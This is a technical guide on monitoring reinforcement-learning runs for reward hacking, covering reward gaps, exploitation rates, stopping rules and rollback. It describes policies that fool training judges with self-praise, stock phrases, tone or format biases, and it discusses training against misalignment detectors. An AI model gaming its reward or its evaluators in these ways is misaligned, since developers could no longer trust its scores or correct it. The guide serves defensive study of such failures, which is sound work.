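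Wang and colleagues divided each run's rewards by a single number to compare runs that used deliberately biased judges. This makes reward sizes similar across runs but doesn't align two judges within a run. The divisor also depends on the largest score in the whole run, so it can't be calculated until the run is over.

Some scores can't be meaningfully converted to a common scale, so only the directions of their curves can be compared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits separate ratings from the judgements of each reward model and of a common gold judge. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Because the ratings are fitted separately, the difference between 1,972 and 502 is meaningless, but the opposite movements are informative. The paper reports only a divergence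 between the two scores and does not claim that people would have found the answers worse.

### Removing the starting offset

Two judges rarely give the same average even before training, since one may simply be stricter. Because a constant bias only shifts a curve, Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, only whether the curves diverge. Subtracting the starting gap makes this easier to see:

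$$\Delta G(t) = G(t) - G(0)$$

A gap of 0.12 at step 0 and 0.15 at step 100 gives a change of 0.03.

The subtraction removes only a constant difference between the judges. If an improvement that raises the oracle's score by 0.10 raises the training judge's by 0.15, then a real improvement of 0.20 on the oracle's scale widens the gap by 0.10, even without reward hacking. The subtraction also doesn't remove bias that changes during training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves can't rule out such bias, so they also looked at which criteria the judges scored differently and how the answers had changed.

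### Drawing the curves and their uncertainty

The clearest layout has two panels. The first shows the average training reward and the stronger judge's average score on the same vertical axis, and the second shows the change in the gap between them. Giving the judge's scores a separate vertical axis is risky because the choice of range can make the same two curves look parallel or far apart.

Mahmoud and colleagues drew 95% confidence bands by bootstrapping. A program draws 300 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 300 evaluation prompts, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the average. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the band. Each draw should keep all of a prompt's scores together, including those from both judges and from step 0, because they are correlated. The change in the gap needs its own band, because whether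 the two curves' bands overlap is a poor guide to whether the gap has grown.

Such bands don't show how much a second training run might differ. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) plots the mean of three runs with different random seeds. It also reports its main results under each of two gold reward models, under their average, and under a language-model judge, and the results point in the same direction each time. Someone with more than one oracle can also report results for each one separately, because an average could hide a disagreement between them.

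Wang and colleagues smoothed their curves by averaging each point with the two steps before it and the two after. This works if every step has a score, but with checkpoints 25 steps apart, the same window would span 100 steps. The latest smoothed values would also change as new checkpoints were added. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* plots its measured points without smoothing or filling in missing steps, which is the safer default.

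### Training steps or KL divergence

Training steps are the natural horizontal axis for someone supervising a run, because they have to decide which step to stop at or go back to. But a higher learning rate can move the policy much further in the same number of steps, so step 200 of one run may not be comparable with step 200 of another.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and the developer can estimate it from the saved answers without any oracle calls. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* plots its rewards against the square root of KL divergence, the same distance that Gao and colleagues used. Tracking KL divergence also showed that validation started too late in the paper's pilot run. KL divergence had passed 4, a distance of 2, before the first validation point, so the researchers reran the pilot with validation every 10 steps.

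However, KL divergence is summed over all the tokens in an answer. If the policy's answers become four times as long while its difference from the starting model per token stays the same, its KL divergence becomes four times as high. Average length grew about that much in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, so part of a rise in KL divergence may come from length alone. KL divergence can also level off or fall, particularly with a penalty, which makes checkpoints bunch together or the curve double back.

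Training steps are therefore the best x-axis for the main plot. A second plot against KL divergence, with each point labeled with its step, helps compare runs with different learning rates.

### Reward from training batches

The average reward logged at each training step and the oracle scores from the monitoring set come from different answers to different prompts, so plotting them together does not show the reward gap.

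The figures from Yang and colleagues show how large the error can be. Late in their medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy (the average of steps 400 to 600), the training reward on the run's own prompts was 98.0%. On HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts, the oracle gave 28.2% and the training judge gave 68.5%, a gap of 40.3 points on the same answers. Plotting the logged reward against the oracle would have shown a gap of 69.8 points, including 29.5 points unrelated to disagreement between the judges.

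In their science run, the same mistake would have added only 7.2 points. Because the error depends on the prompts and can change as the policy learns its training prompts, the developer can't correct it with a fixed adjustment. The developer can still plot the logged reward as a separate, labeled line. Yang and colleagues used their logged reward to check that a remedy for reward hacking hadn't simply slowed training.

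### The reward gap and wrong credits

When both judges use the same rubric, the reward gap comes only from differences in judging, but opposite errors cancel out. If all criteria have equal weight, the gap is the share of criteria that only the training judge credits minus the share that only the oracle credits. Yang and colleagues call the first share the overclaim fraction and track it separately. In a breakdown of answers at step 600, the training judge missed at most 3.1% of criteria that the oracle credited, so there was little to cancel. With a different training judge that was too generous on half of the criteria and too strict on the other half, the gap could be zero.

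A change in the gap also doesn't show which score moved. In a medical experiment by Tian and colleagues, a modified training algorithm reduced the gap from 0.294 to 0.232, while the independent judge's score rose from 0.271 to 0.317. About three quarters of the reduction came from the higher judge score, and the rest from a lower training reward. The gap would have shrunk by the same amount if the judge's score had stayed the same and the training reward had fallen by 0.062, so the plot needs both curves.

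### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues call the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects the exploitation rate. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier credits it at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. With each criterion weighted as in the rubric, the rate is

$$\text{Exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all monitoring prompts. $N_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if every panel member rejects it. Both are 0 otherwise. If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 50%. Leaving older credits out of the rate excludes most of what the starting model could already do.

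A high exploitation rate at the first checkpoint may be ordinary judging error. For example, a policy might be scored on 1,000 equally weighted criteria at two checkpoints, with answers that meet 300 criteria at both, fail 650 at both, and meet 50 only at the second. If the verifier credits every criterion that an answer meets, plus a random 10% of those it fails each time, it will newly credit about 45 of the 50, having wrongly credited the other 5 before. It will also newly credit about 59 of the 650 that the answers still fail. A perfect panel would reject those 59 of the roughly 104 newly credited criteria, so the exploitation rate would be 57% without any reward hacking.

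The starting values of 39% in medicine and 63% in science under the weak verifier are therefore not alarming by themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues plotted the change since the first measurement.

A rise in the rate is stronger evidence than a high starting value, but the rate can also rise just because real learning has slowed. If the policy in the example learned only 20 new criteria, with 680 unmet at both checkpoints, the verifier would newly credit 18 correctly and 61 wrongly, and the rate would go up to 77%. The number of wrong credits would barely change, whereas a policy that was getting better at fooling the verifier would push it up. Both the rate and the number of wrong credits are worth plotting, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

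The exploitation rate requires a verdict on each criterion, so it doesn't work with a reward model that returns a single number. Late in a run there may also be few new credits, which makes the rate noisy. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a measure based on high-scoring answers, and left it blank whenever there were fewer than 20 such answers.

The unanimity rule makes the rate conservative, but the rate is not a strict lower bound on human disagreement, because all three judges can be wrong together. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the unanimous verdicts with those of experts and found a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, about the same as for individual panel members.

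### The reward hacking rate and newly rewarded failures

Yao and colleagues define the reward hacking rate as the share of answers that the oracle labels as hacking. For this measure, their judge read one answer at a time and looked for signs such as a needless refusal, a stock phrase or a reply that ignored the question.

This rate measures how common the bad behaviour is, which an average score can't show. But it depends on the list of signs in the judge's prompt, so it could miss tricks that aren't on the list. It also includes habits the starting model already had, and a judge reading a single answer can't easily tell a learned trick from an ordinary mistake.

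The newly rewarded failure rate uses the same labels but covers only the prompts on which the policy earns a higher training reward than the starting model did. Suppose the oracle labels 40 of 100 answers as hacking, and the training reward has risen on 60 of the prompts, including 30 with hacking answers. The reward hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward went up.

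Yao and colleagues interpret such a difference as a sign that training is creating failures, but the formula doesn't account for whether the starting model's answer was already hacked. A bad answer that became slightly longer and got slightly more reward would count as newly rewarded. Labelling the starting answers too, and counting only prompts where the label changed, would fix this but require a one-time extra oracle call per prompt.

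### Why an average isn't enough

An average can improve while many answers get worse, and the worse rate measures how many. It is the share of prompts on which the oracle scores the policy's answer below the starting model's:

$$\text{Worse rate} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } s_{\text{policy}} < s_{\text{start}}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

Yao and colleagues report it alongside the average change in the oracle score, which they call the "Reward-Oracle Gap". Despite its name, this measure doesn't use the training reward. A positive Reward-Oracle Gap is a good sign because it means the oracle scores the new answers higher on average, whereas a growing reward gap is a warning.

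With the answer-aware reward, the 32-billion-parameter policy improved by an average of 0.22 points out of 10, but its answers got worse on 26.4% of the test prompts (about 84 of 320). If each of those answers lost one point, the other 236 gained about 0.65 points on average. The 2-billion-parameter policy improved by an average of 0.21 points, but 40.0% of its answers got worse. Someone who saw only the averages would think training had worked equally well for both.

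Some answers may score worse because of noise. In a null test comparing two batches from the starting model, if 40% of the pairs tied, about 30% would be "worse" by chance. Counting only drops of at least one point, or plotting the whole distribution of changes, also helps separate small fluctuations from serious declines.

In these comparisons, the judge's prompt listed the starting model's answer first and the policy's second, and labelled them as the baseline and the trained model. The judge might favour the second answer because of its label, so it is better to remove the labels and randomise the order.

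### Reading a run checkpoint by checkpoint

The table shows an invented run in which both judges score the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle score | Reward gap | Change in training reward | Change in oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – | – |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| 75 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.06 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
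| 100 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| 125 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 150 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| 175 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.28 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

With 300 fixed prompts, a change in either score or in the gap from one checkpoint to another has a margin of error of about 0.034. This uses the same assumptions as before, a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.5, and applies them to each score as well as to the gap.

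Up to step 75, both scores rise, and the oracle score gains more than 70% as much as the training reward. The answers are clearly getting better even though the gap triples from 0.02 to 0.06, so looking only at the gap could raise a false alarm.

At step 100 the oracle score gains half as much as the training reward, and at step 125 it gains only a fifth as much. The policy may be running out of real improvements, or it may have begun to hack the reward. You can't tell which from the curves, so this is a good time to read the answers on which the judges disagree most.

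The oracle score dips by 0.01 at step 150, well within the margin of error. By step 175 it is 0.03 below its peak, which still isn't quite conclusive. The drop reaches 0.06 at step 200, which is clearly more than noise, but this is 75 steps after the peak. The stopping rule should specify how long to wait for that certainty.

The training reward alone would not have revealed the reward hacking. Its gains shrink smoothly from 0.08 to 0.02, much as they would in a run that was levelling off without reward hacking. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would mean keeping step 200, which the oracle scores below step 75 despite a 0.20 increase in training reward.

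## Setting an alarm, finding the cause and responding

In the invented run, the fall in the oracle score became conclusive only at step 200, 75 steps after the peak. A developer who judges the curves by eye may wait that long in one run and stop too early in the next. A safer approach is to write down beforehand how large a change will trigger an alarm and how the developer will respond.

### Dating the onset with a known bias

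Testing an alarm requires runs in which someone can tell when reward hacking began, the *onset*. Wang and colleagues created such runs with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a rubric judge. One judge grades the answer against the rubric. Another checks only for a chosen feature, such as a sentence praising the answer, and gives a bonus if it finds one:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

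Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the biased score, and the clean score serves as the oracle score. Because the two scores differ only by the bonus, the reward gap is 0.5 times the share of answers that get it. A gap of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers got the bonus.

Their rule puts the onset at the first step where the reward gap and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut both reach a threshold. High-scoring answers are those with a training reward of at least 0.99, and a program finds the shortcut by matching text patterns. For each step, the researchers average both signals over the five steps centred on it.

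Since no threshold is obviously right, the analysis used 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each pair gives a candidate onset. The most common candidate becomes the official onset, and the earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

| Task | Added bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Width | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 | 1.02 |
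| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 | 0.53 |

In two other settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bias. The odds ratio in the last column compares how often good and poor answers contained the shortcut during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut was more common in good answers. Within each task, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset, probably because training reinforces whatever habits good answers already have. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason to count common habits, such as stock closing phrases, from step 0.

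The widths show how much an onset depends on the threshold. With the bias towards particular words on health questions, hacking spread so fast that all 12 pairs gave onsets within 4 steps of each other. The format bias spread slowly, and the same 12 pairs gave onsets up to 142 steps apart. Wang and colleagues caution that their onsets are working references, not the truth. Five of them also rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers, without knowing the training step, and any two gave the same rating 85% of the time. This agreement supports their judgement of single answers more than it supports the onsets.

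In a live run, developers can apply the rule only if they already know the shortcut, which they usually discover by reading answers after the gap has opened. The centred average also uses later checkpoints, which would delay an alarm by 50 steps if checkpoints were 25 steps apart. A live alarm has to average the current checkpoint with earlier ones instead.

The onset of hacking in one run is also a poor guide to the onset in the next. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a later milestone, the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. Across 325 runs on coding problems, this step varied even between runs with the same starting model, prompts and settings. When five runs were used to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. Starting models that hacked more often didn't always reach the milestone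 sooner.

### Stopping after successive falls

A simpler rule uses only the independent score. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for cloud platforms that train many customers' models at once. When a job's evaluation score falls $k$ times in a row (2 by default), the program ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs.

The rule was tested on simulated score curves. Each simulation had 200 jobs, about 80% of them reinforcement learning. In 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising, apart from noise. The program evaluated these jobs after every 15% of training.

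| Stopping rule | Share of stopped jobs that were hacking | Share of hacking jobs stopped | Share of other jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in training, for every reinforcement learning job | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The last column understates the share of healthy reinforcement learning jobs that the rules stop. Stopping every reinforcement learning job stops all the healthy ones, but the column gives 64.5% for that rule, so it must also count other kinds of fine-tuning among the healthy jobs. If all the two-fall rule's mistaken stops were reinforcement learning jobs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy ones, which is still a good result.

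The best $k$ depends on how often the program evaluates. With $k = 1$, the rule stopped 127 jobs, although only about 92 were hacking. With $k = 3$ it stopped 57, and with $k = 4$ only 2, because a job that peaks 65% of the way through has time for only two or three more evaluations. The rule saved more compute when evaluations were more frequent. It saved 24.1% of the planned compute with an evaluation every 5% of training, 9.9% with one every 15% and 0.7% with one every 30%. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report how many healthy jobs it stopped at each frequency, and closely spaced scores differ less, so noise can more easily reverse their order.

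Noise reduces the rule's accuracy. When the scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, 91.3% of the jobs it stopped were hacking, and it caught 88.9% of hacking jobs. At 0.12, these figures were 81.1% and 69.6%.

A bigger worry is that the simulated healthy jobs kept improving, while many real runs level off. On a flat curve with independent noise, any three successive scores are equally likely to come in each of six orders. They therefore fall twice in a row one time in six, however small the noise is. If two successive falls trigger the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over eight checkpoints is 67%. Requiring three successive falls lowers it to 17%. It is better to require the total fall to exceed the margin of error, as well as requiring successive falls.

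### Both kinds of rule on the invented run

The table shows the results of applying the two approaches to the invented run from the previous section. The gap rule averages the current reward gap with the previous two and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.10.

| Step | Oracle score | Reward gap | Mean of last three gaps | Successive falls in oracle score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
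| 75 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.040 | 0 | – |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.063 | 0 | – |
| 125 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.093 | 0 | – |
| 150 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.133 | 1 | Gap alarm |
| 175 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.180 | 2 | Stop, keep step 125 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.230 | 3 | – |

The gap rule raises an alarm at step 150, one checkpoint after the oracle score peaks. With $k = 2$, the successive-fall rule stops the run at step 175 and keeps the checkpoint from step 125. A five-point centred average reaches exactly 0.10 at step 100 and would date the onset to that step, but nobody could calculate that value before step 150.

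The gap alarm comes sooner but is weaker evidence of a problem, because the gap can widen while the answers are still improving. Its timing also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.08 would trigger it at step 125, and one of 0.15 only at step 175. The successive-fall rule responds to an actual loss of quality, but the oracle's score has fallen by only 0.03 at step 175, slightly less than the margin of error.

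The two can be used together for responses of different severity. The developer could pause the run to investigate when the mean gap passes its threshold and the oracle score is no higher than it was two checkpoints earlier. Here that happens at step 150, when the oracle score is 0.52, the same as at step 100. The developer could abandon later checkpoints only if the oracle score falls from its peak by more than the margin of error. The threshold for pausing can be much more sensitive because a mistaken pause delays the run by a few hours.

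When the rule stops a noisy run, the best checkpoint can be more than $k$ evaluations old, although Zhang and colleagues say it is always exactly $k$. For example, if $k = 2$ and the scores are 0.53, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48, the rule stops at the last one. The score two evaluations earlier was 0.51, but the best score, 0.53, came four evaluations earlier. The program should therefore record which checkpoint scored highest instead of counting back $k$ evaluations.

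### False alarms from repeated checks

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable if one uses it once. A run of 450 steps with a check every 25 steps uses it 18 times, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{18} = 60\%$$

In practice the tests are not fully independent. For example, if every checkpoint is compared with step 0, an unlucky set of scores at step 0 affects all 18 comparisons. The chance of at least one false alarm is then lower than 60%, but usually still far above 5%.

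The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the 18 tests, which gives each one 0.28%. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Under the assumptions used for the invented run, a change has to reach 0.052 to count as significant, up from 0.034. Detecting a change of 0.05 as reliably as before would take about 530 fixed prompts instead of 280.

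Confirming each alarm on the reserve of unused prompts takes fewer oracle scores, because the extra scores are needed only after an alarm. If a check at the 5% level triggers an alarm and the developer repeats the comparison on new prompts at the same level, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is 0.25% for one check and about 4% over 18 checks. Confirmation also corrects for the luck that partly explains a peak and makes the fall after it look larger than it is.

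A third option is a running test, which the developer can check any number of times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one for yes/no outcomes. Suppose the oracle finds at most 10% of answers badly overrated in a healthy run, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each badly overrated answer multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and every other answer multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. In a healthy run these factors average at most 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm level of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

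In one example, the oracle checks 50 new answers at each of four checkpoints and finds 5, 6, 10 and 14 overrated. The total after each checkpoint is 0.16, 0.06, 0.53 and 125, so the alarm sounds at the fourth. The published version averages over many possible rates, so the developer doesn't have to guess a rate such as 20%.

The guarantee requires each new answer to have at most a 10% chance of being overrated, given everything seen so far, but the answers don't have to be independent. A fixed monitoring set breaks the 10% limit, because a prompt whose answer was overrated at one checkpoint will probably have an overrated answer at the next. The running test therefore needs fresh prompts at every checkpoint. A long healthy period pushes the total far below 1, which delays the alarm when hacking starts.

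The data given to the alarm matters as much as the statistical method. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a pipeline that releases changes to a language-model system based on automatic evaluations and tests only some of them on users. From the seventh round, reward hacking makes the evaluations misleading. A detector given only the user tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs. With audits added at a rate of 0.4, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 rounds after it began, and raised a false alarm before then in 2.5%.

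The audits also cut harmful releases after the break from 59 per run to 23. Using the same audits to keep recalibrating the evaluation, without an alarm, cut them to 31. In a training run, the equivalent mistake would be to send the oracle only the answers the training judge is unsure about, because the judge often confidently gives successful tricks full marks.

### What the directions of the curves suggest

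Once an alarm has sounded, the directions of the two scores narrow down the explanation.

If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving, and the run can continue even if the gap is widening slowly. However, a trick that fools both judges would also raise both scores, and comparing the scores cannot reveal it.

If the training reward rises while the oracle score stays flat, the policy may have reached the limit of its ability and begun to gain reward without improving its answers, as may have happened after step 200 in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier science run. Alternatively, the answers may still be improving in ways the oracle's scale is too coarse to register. This pattern justifies pausing to investigate, but not yet returning to an earlier checkpoint.

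The strongest warning is a training reward that rises while the oracle score falls. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the oracle score peaked at 31.2%. The oracle score then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In their science run, the oracle score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge can't explain why the scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that changes with the policy can.

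If both scores fall, reward hacking is unlikely, because it raises the training reward. More probable causes are a learning rate that is too high, a length limit that cuts answers short, or a fault in the scoring program. However, the policy could still be exploiting a penalty that the monitoring scores leave out, so this is worth checking. For example, if the training program deducts points for length, a policy can raise its total reward by writing answers so short that both judges give them lower scores.

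### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap has at least six possible causes. The table lists the cheapest tests first.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle has changed or is failing | Rescore the saved answers from step 0, and compare failure rates | The old answers get a different average, or more calls fail |
| Selection on noise | Sample new answers from the same checkpoint and score all of them | The gap shrinks |
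| Overfitting to training prompts | Compare training prompts with held-out prompts | Both scores rise on training prompts only |
| Different scales, or saturation | Score honest improvements of known quality with both judges | The same gap appears, or the oracle can't tell good answers from better ones |
| The oracle is wrong | Have experts mark disputed answers without seeing any scores | The experts side with the training judge |
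| Reward hacking | Remove the suspected trick and rescore | The training reward drops and the oracle score doesn't |

Rescoring old answers comes first because it needs only 300 oracle calls and can show within minutes whether the oracle has changed. The answers are the same as before, so any change in their average score, apart from random variation in the oracle's scoring, comes from a change in the oracle.

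Choosing answers by their training reward can create a gap between reward and true quality without any hacking, because the choice favours answers that the judge happened to overrate. Suppose true quality and the training judge's random error both have a standard deviation of 0.10 across the answers to a prompt. If the developer looks only at the highest-scoring of 16 answers, its training reward will be about 0.25 above the average but its true quality only 0.125 above, a gap of 0.125. Choosing a checkpoint for its high training reward creates the same problem. Independent noise can also widen the gap during training, but it can't explain a real fall in the stronger judge's score.

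To test for a difference in scale, the developer needs answers that are better for reasons unrelated to the run, such as answers by a stronger model or by experts. If these raise the oracle score by 0.10 and the training reward by 0.15, real improvement should raise the training reward 1.5 times as fast as the oracle score. In the invented run, the training reward rises by 0.15 and the oracle score by 0.11 from step 25 to step 75, a ratio of about 1.4, which is close to the expected 1.5. From step 25 to step 200, they rise by 0.35 and 0.09, a ratio of 3.9, which is too large for a difference in scale alone to explain.

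Checking whether the oracle is wrong requires human labels. The labelled sample should include some randomly chosen answers, because the largest disagreements contain the worst mistakes of both judges and so can't show which judge is more accurate overall. Hidden tests need a similar check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in code, found honest solutions that failed hidden tests because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each of them failed just one hidden test, so the number of failures is a useful clue to whether a solution is honest.

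Editing the answers can show what affects each judge's scores. Wang and colleagues' survey describes evaluator stress tests, which compare how much a score changes after edits to the formatting and after edits that damage the content. It makes sense to test both judges. If the training judge takes off 0.15 for lost headings and 0.02 for a wrong dose, while the oracle does the reverse, the training reward is at fault.

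Editing answers provides the most direct evidence of reward hacking. After finding a suspicious habit, the developer removes it from some answers from late in training and adds it to some from the starting model, without changing their content. If the training reward falls when the habit is removed and rises when it is added, but the oracle score doesn't change, the training judge is rewarding the habit.

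These causes can occur together, so finding a small change in the oracle doesn't rule out reward hacking. The developer should correct each fault and see how much of the gap remains.

### Pausing, reading and rolling back

Before pausing the run, the program should save the optimiser's state as well as the policy, so that training can resume exactly where it stopped if the alarm was false. It should also save every answer and score. Other jobs can use the processors during the pause.

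Next, someone reads the answers with the largest gaps. About 30 of these, mixed with 30 random answers and the starting model's answers to the same prompts, are enough to find a common trick. The readers shouldn't know which checkpoint an answer came from. They can mark the trick as absent, emerging or dominant, using the three-level scale that Wang and colleagues used in CHERRL. Once they can describe the trick, a text search or a cheap model can count how often it appears at every saved checkpoint. These counts show when the trick began better than the gap does.

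The response should depend on how serious the trick is. In CHERRL, reinforcement learning without an added bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Policies that exploited a bias towards particular words or tone finished at 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the starting model but without most of the possible improvement. The policy that learned to praise itself finished at 36.1, well below where it began.

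Which checkpoint to return to depends on what the developer will use it for. To release a model, they can take the checkpoint with the highest oracle score, or an earlier one whose score is equal within the margin of error. In the invented run, these are steps 125 and 100. To continue training, they should go back further, to a checkpoint where the trick was still rare. A sizeable share of the answers at step 125 may already use the trick, and removing it would take many training steps even with a well-repaired reward.

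### Repairing the reward and resuming

If the training judge gives credit for things that aren't in the response, a more accurate judge or a stricter prompt addresses the cause. If the rubric omits something important, it needs a new criterion, and a better judge won't help. Researchers have also tested general ways to make a reward harder to exploit.

Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same subset for all answers to a prompt, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. In their science run with the 8-billion-parameter policy, the oracle score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points without the method. The peaks differed much less, at 69.8% and 67.5%, and in medicine they were almost equal, at 31.5% and 31.2%. The method therefore mostly reduces the damage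 from training for too long, and helps less if the developer already returns to the best checkpoint.

Baldo and colleagues had a language model write penalties during training, and these raised the peak score as well. In the counselling run, the best MindEval score rose from 3.69 to 3.92 and the late average from 3.39 to 3.84. But another model has to check every training answer for the penalised habits. Training on whole conversations did not prevent hacking, even though the reward model's input then included the policy's repetition.

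Another option is to change the training recipe instead of the reward. Deng and colleagues found that presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and that sampling more answers per prompt made it start sooner. They used a simulator fitted to earlier runs to choose new orderings of the same problems, which let the policy train 96.6% longer before half of its answers were hacks. This only delays hacking, but that may be enough if the run ends before hacking starts.

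Before resuming training, the developer should score the saved hacked answers with the repaired reward. The hacked answers should no longer score higher than honest answers to the same prompts. The developer can also run best-of-n selection on samples from the restored checkpoint to see which answers the new reward would favour.

The resumed run also needs a new baseline. The old starting gap was measured with the old reward, so the developer has to rescore the starting model's answers with the new one and reset the alarm threshold. Checks should be more frequent at first, because removing one trick often leads the policy to another, as happened with the retrained counselling reward model.

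### Keeping the oracle out of the reward

If the stronger judge replaces the faulty training reward after a confirmed alarm, the judge can no longer serve as an outside check.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general argument. In its hypothetical example, 90% of developers' training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that doesn't pursue the goals they intended. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned models pass. Suppose 90% of misaligned models fail it. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so choosing a model that passes raises the chance of an aligned one from 10% to 50%. If the developers instead train every model until it passes, passing no longer separates the two groups, and the chance could remain at 10%.

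The post also considers the objection that aligned models may be rarer, and tests weaker, than this. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as other models, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A weak oracle likewise helps little in choosing between runs, even if nobody trains on it.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the sharp division between signals for training and signals for validation. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held back from it, and that the ones held back determine what developers can still measure. The division blurs in practice, because a developer who repairs the reward ten times and keeps the version with the highest oracle score is also optimising for the oracle, though far more weakly than a program that uses it to score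 a million answers.

Keeping a judge out of the reward doesn't fully protect its accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that judges lost accuracy during training whether or not their verdicts were part of the reward.

If the developer still decides to train on the oracle, they need to find and test a replacement first, then have it rescore the saved answers from every checkpoint.

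## What the oracle costs, and cheaper signals between passes

Each pass over the monitoring set costs money and takes time. After a change of oracle, rescoring all the saved answers costs about as much as all the earlier passes combined. For a chat model the cost is usually modest, but it can still limit how often a developer checks. The developer can use cheaper signals to monitor the steps between passes and decide when an extra pass is worthwhile.

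### The cost formula

With $N$ prompts, $A$ answers to each prompt, $J$ judges and $T$ checkpoints, the oracle costs

$$C = N \times A \times J \times T \times (n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes in one call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

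Suppose, for example, that three judges each score one answer to each of 300 prompts, which takes 900 calls per pass. A pass every 25 steps of a 450-step run makes 18 passes, or 16,200 calls. If each call uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, at $4 and $20 per million, it costs 4.2 cents. Each pass then costs about $38, and all 18 cost about $680. A baseline pass on the starting model adds another $38, but it also shows how many tokens a call really uses, so the developer can correct the estimate before training starts.

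Output accounts for 71% of the price, mostly because the judge explains each verdict. Asking for verdicts alone might cut the output to 300 tokens and the price of a call to 1.8 cents, but the developer would lose the explanations. A judge that reasons at length before answering will cost more if the provider bills for that reasoning.

Using one judge instead of three cuts the cost to $227. The other two may add little, since the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. A developer with little money could usually run one judge at each checkpoint and use all three to confirm an alarm. Using fewer prompts also saves money, but a smaller sample can detect only larger changes.

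Scoring every training answer costs far more. A 450-step run with 512 answers per step produces 230,400 answers, and scoring them with the same panel would cost about $29,000. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs each produced about a million answers, which would cost about $126,000 per run to score.

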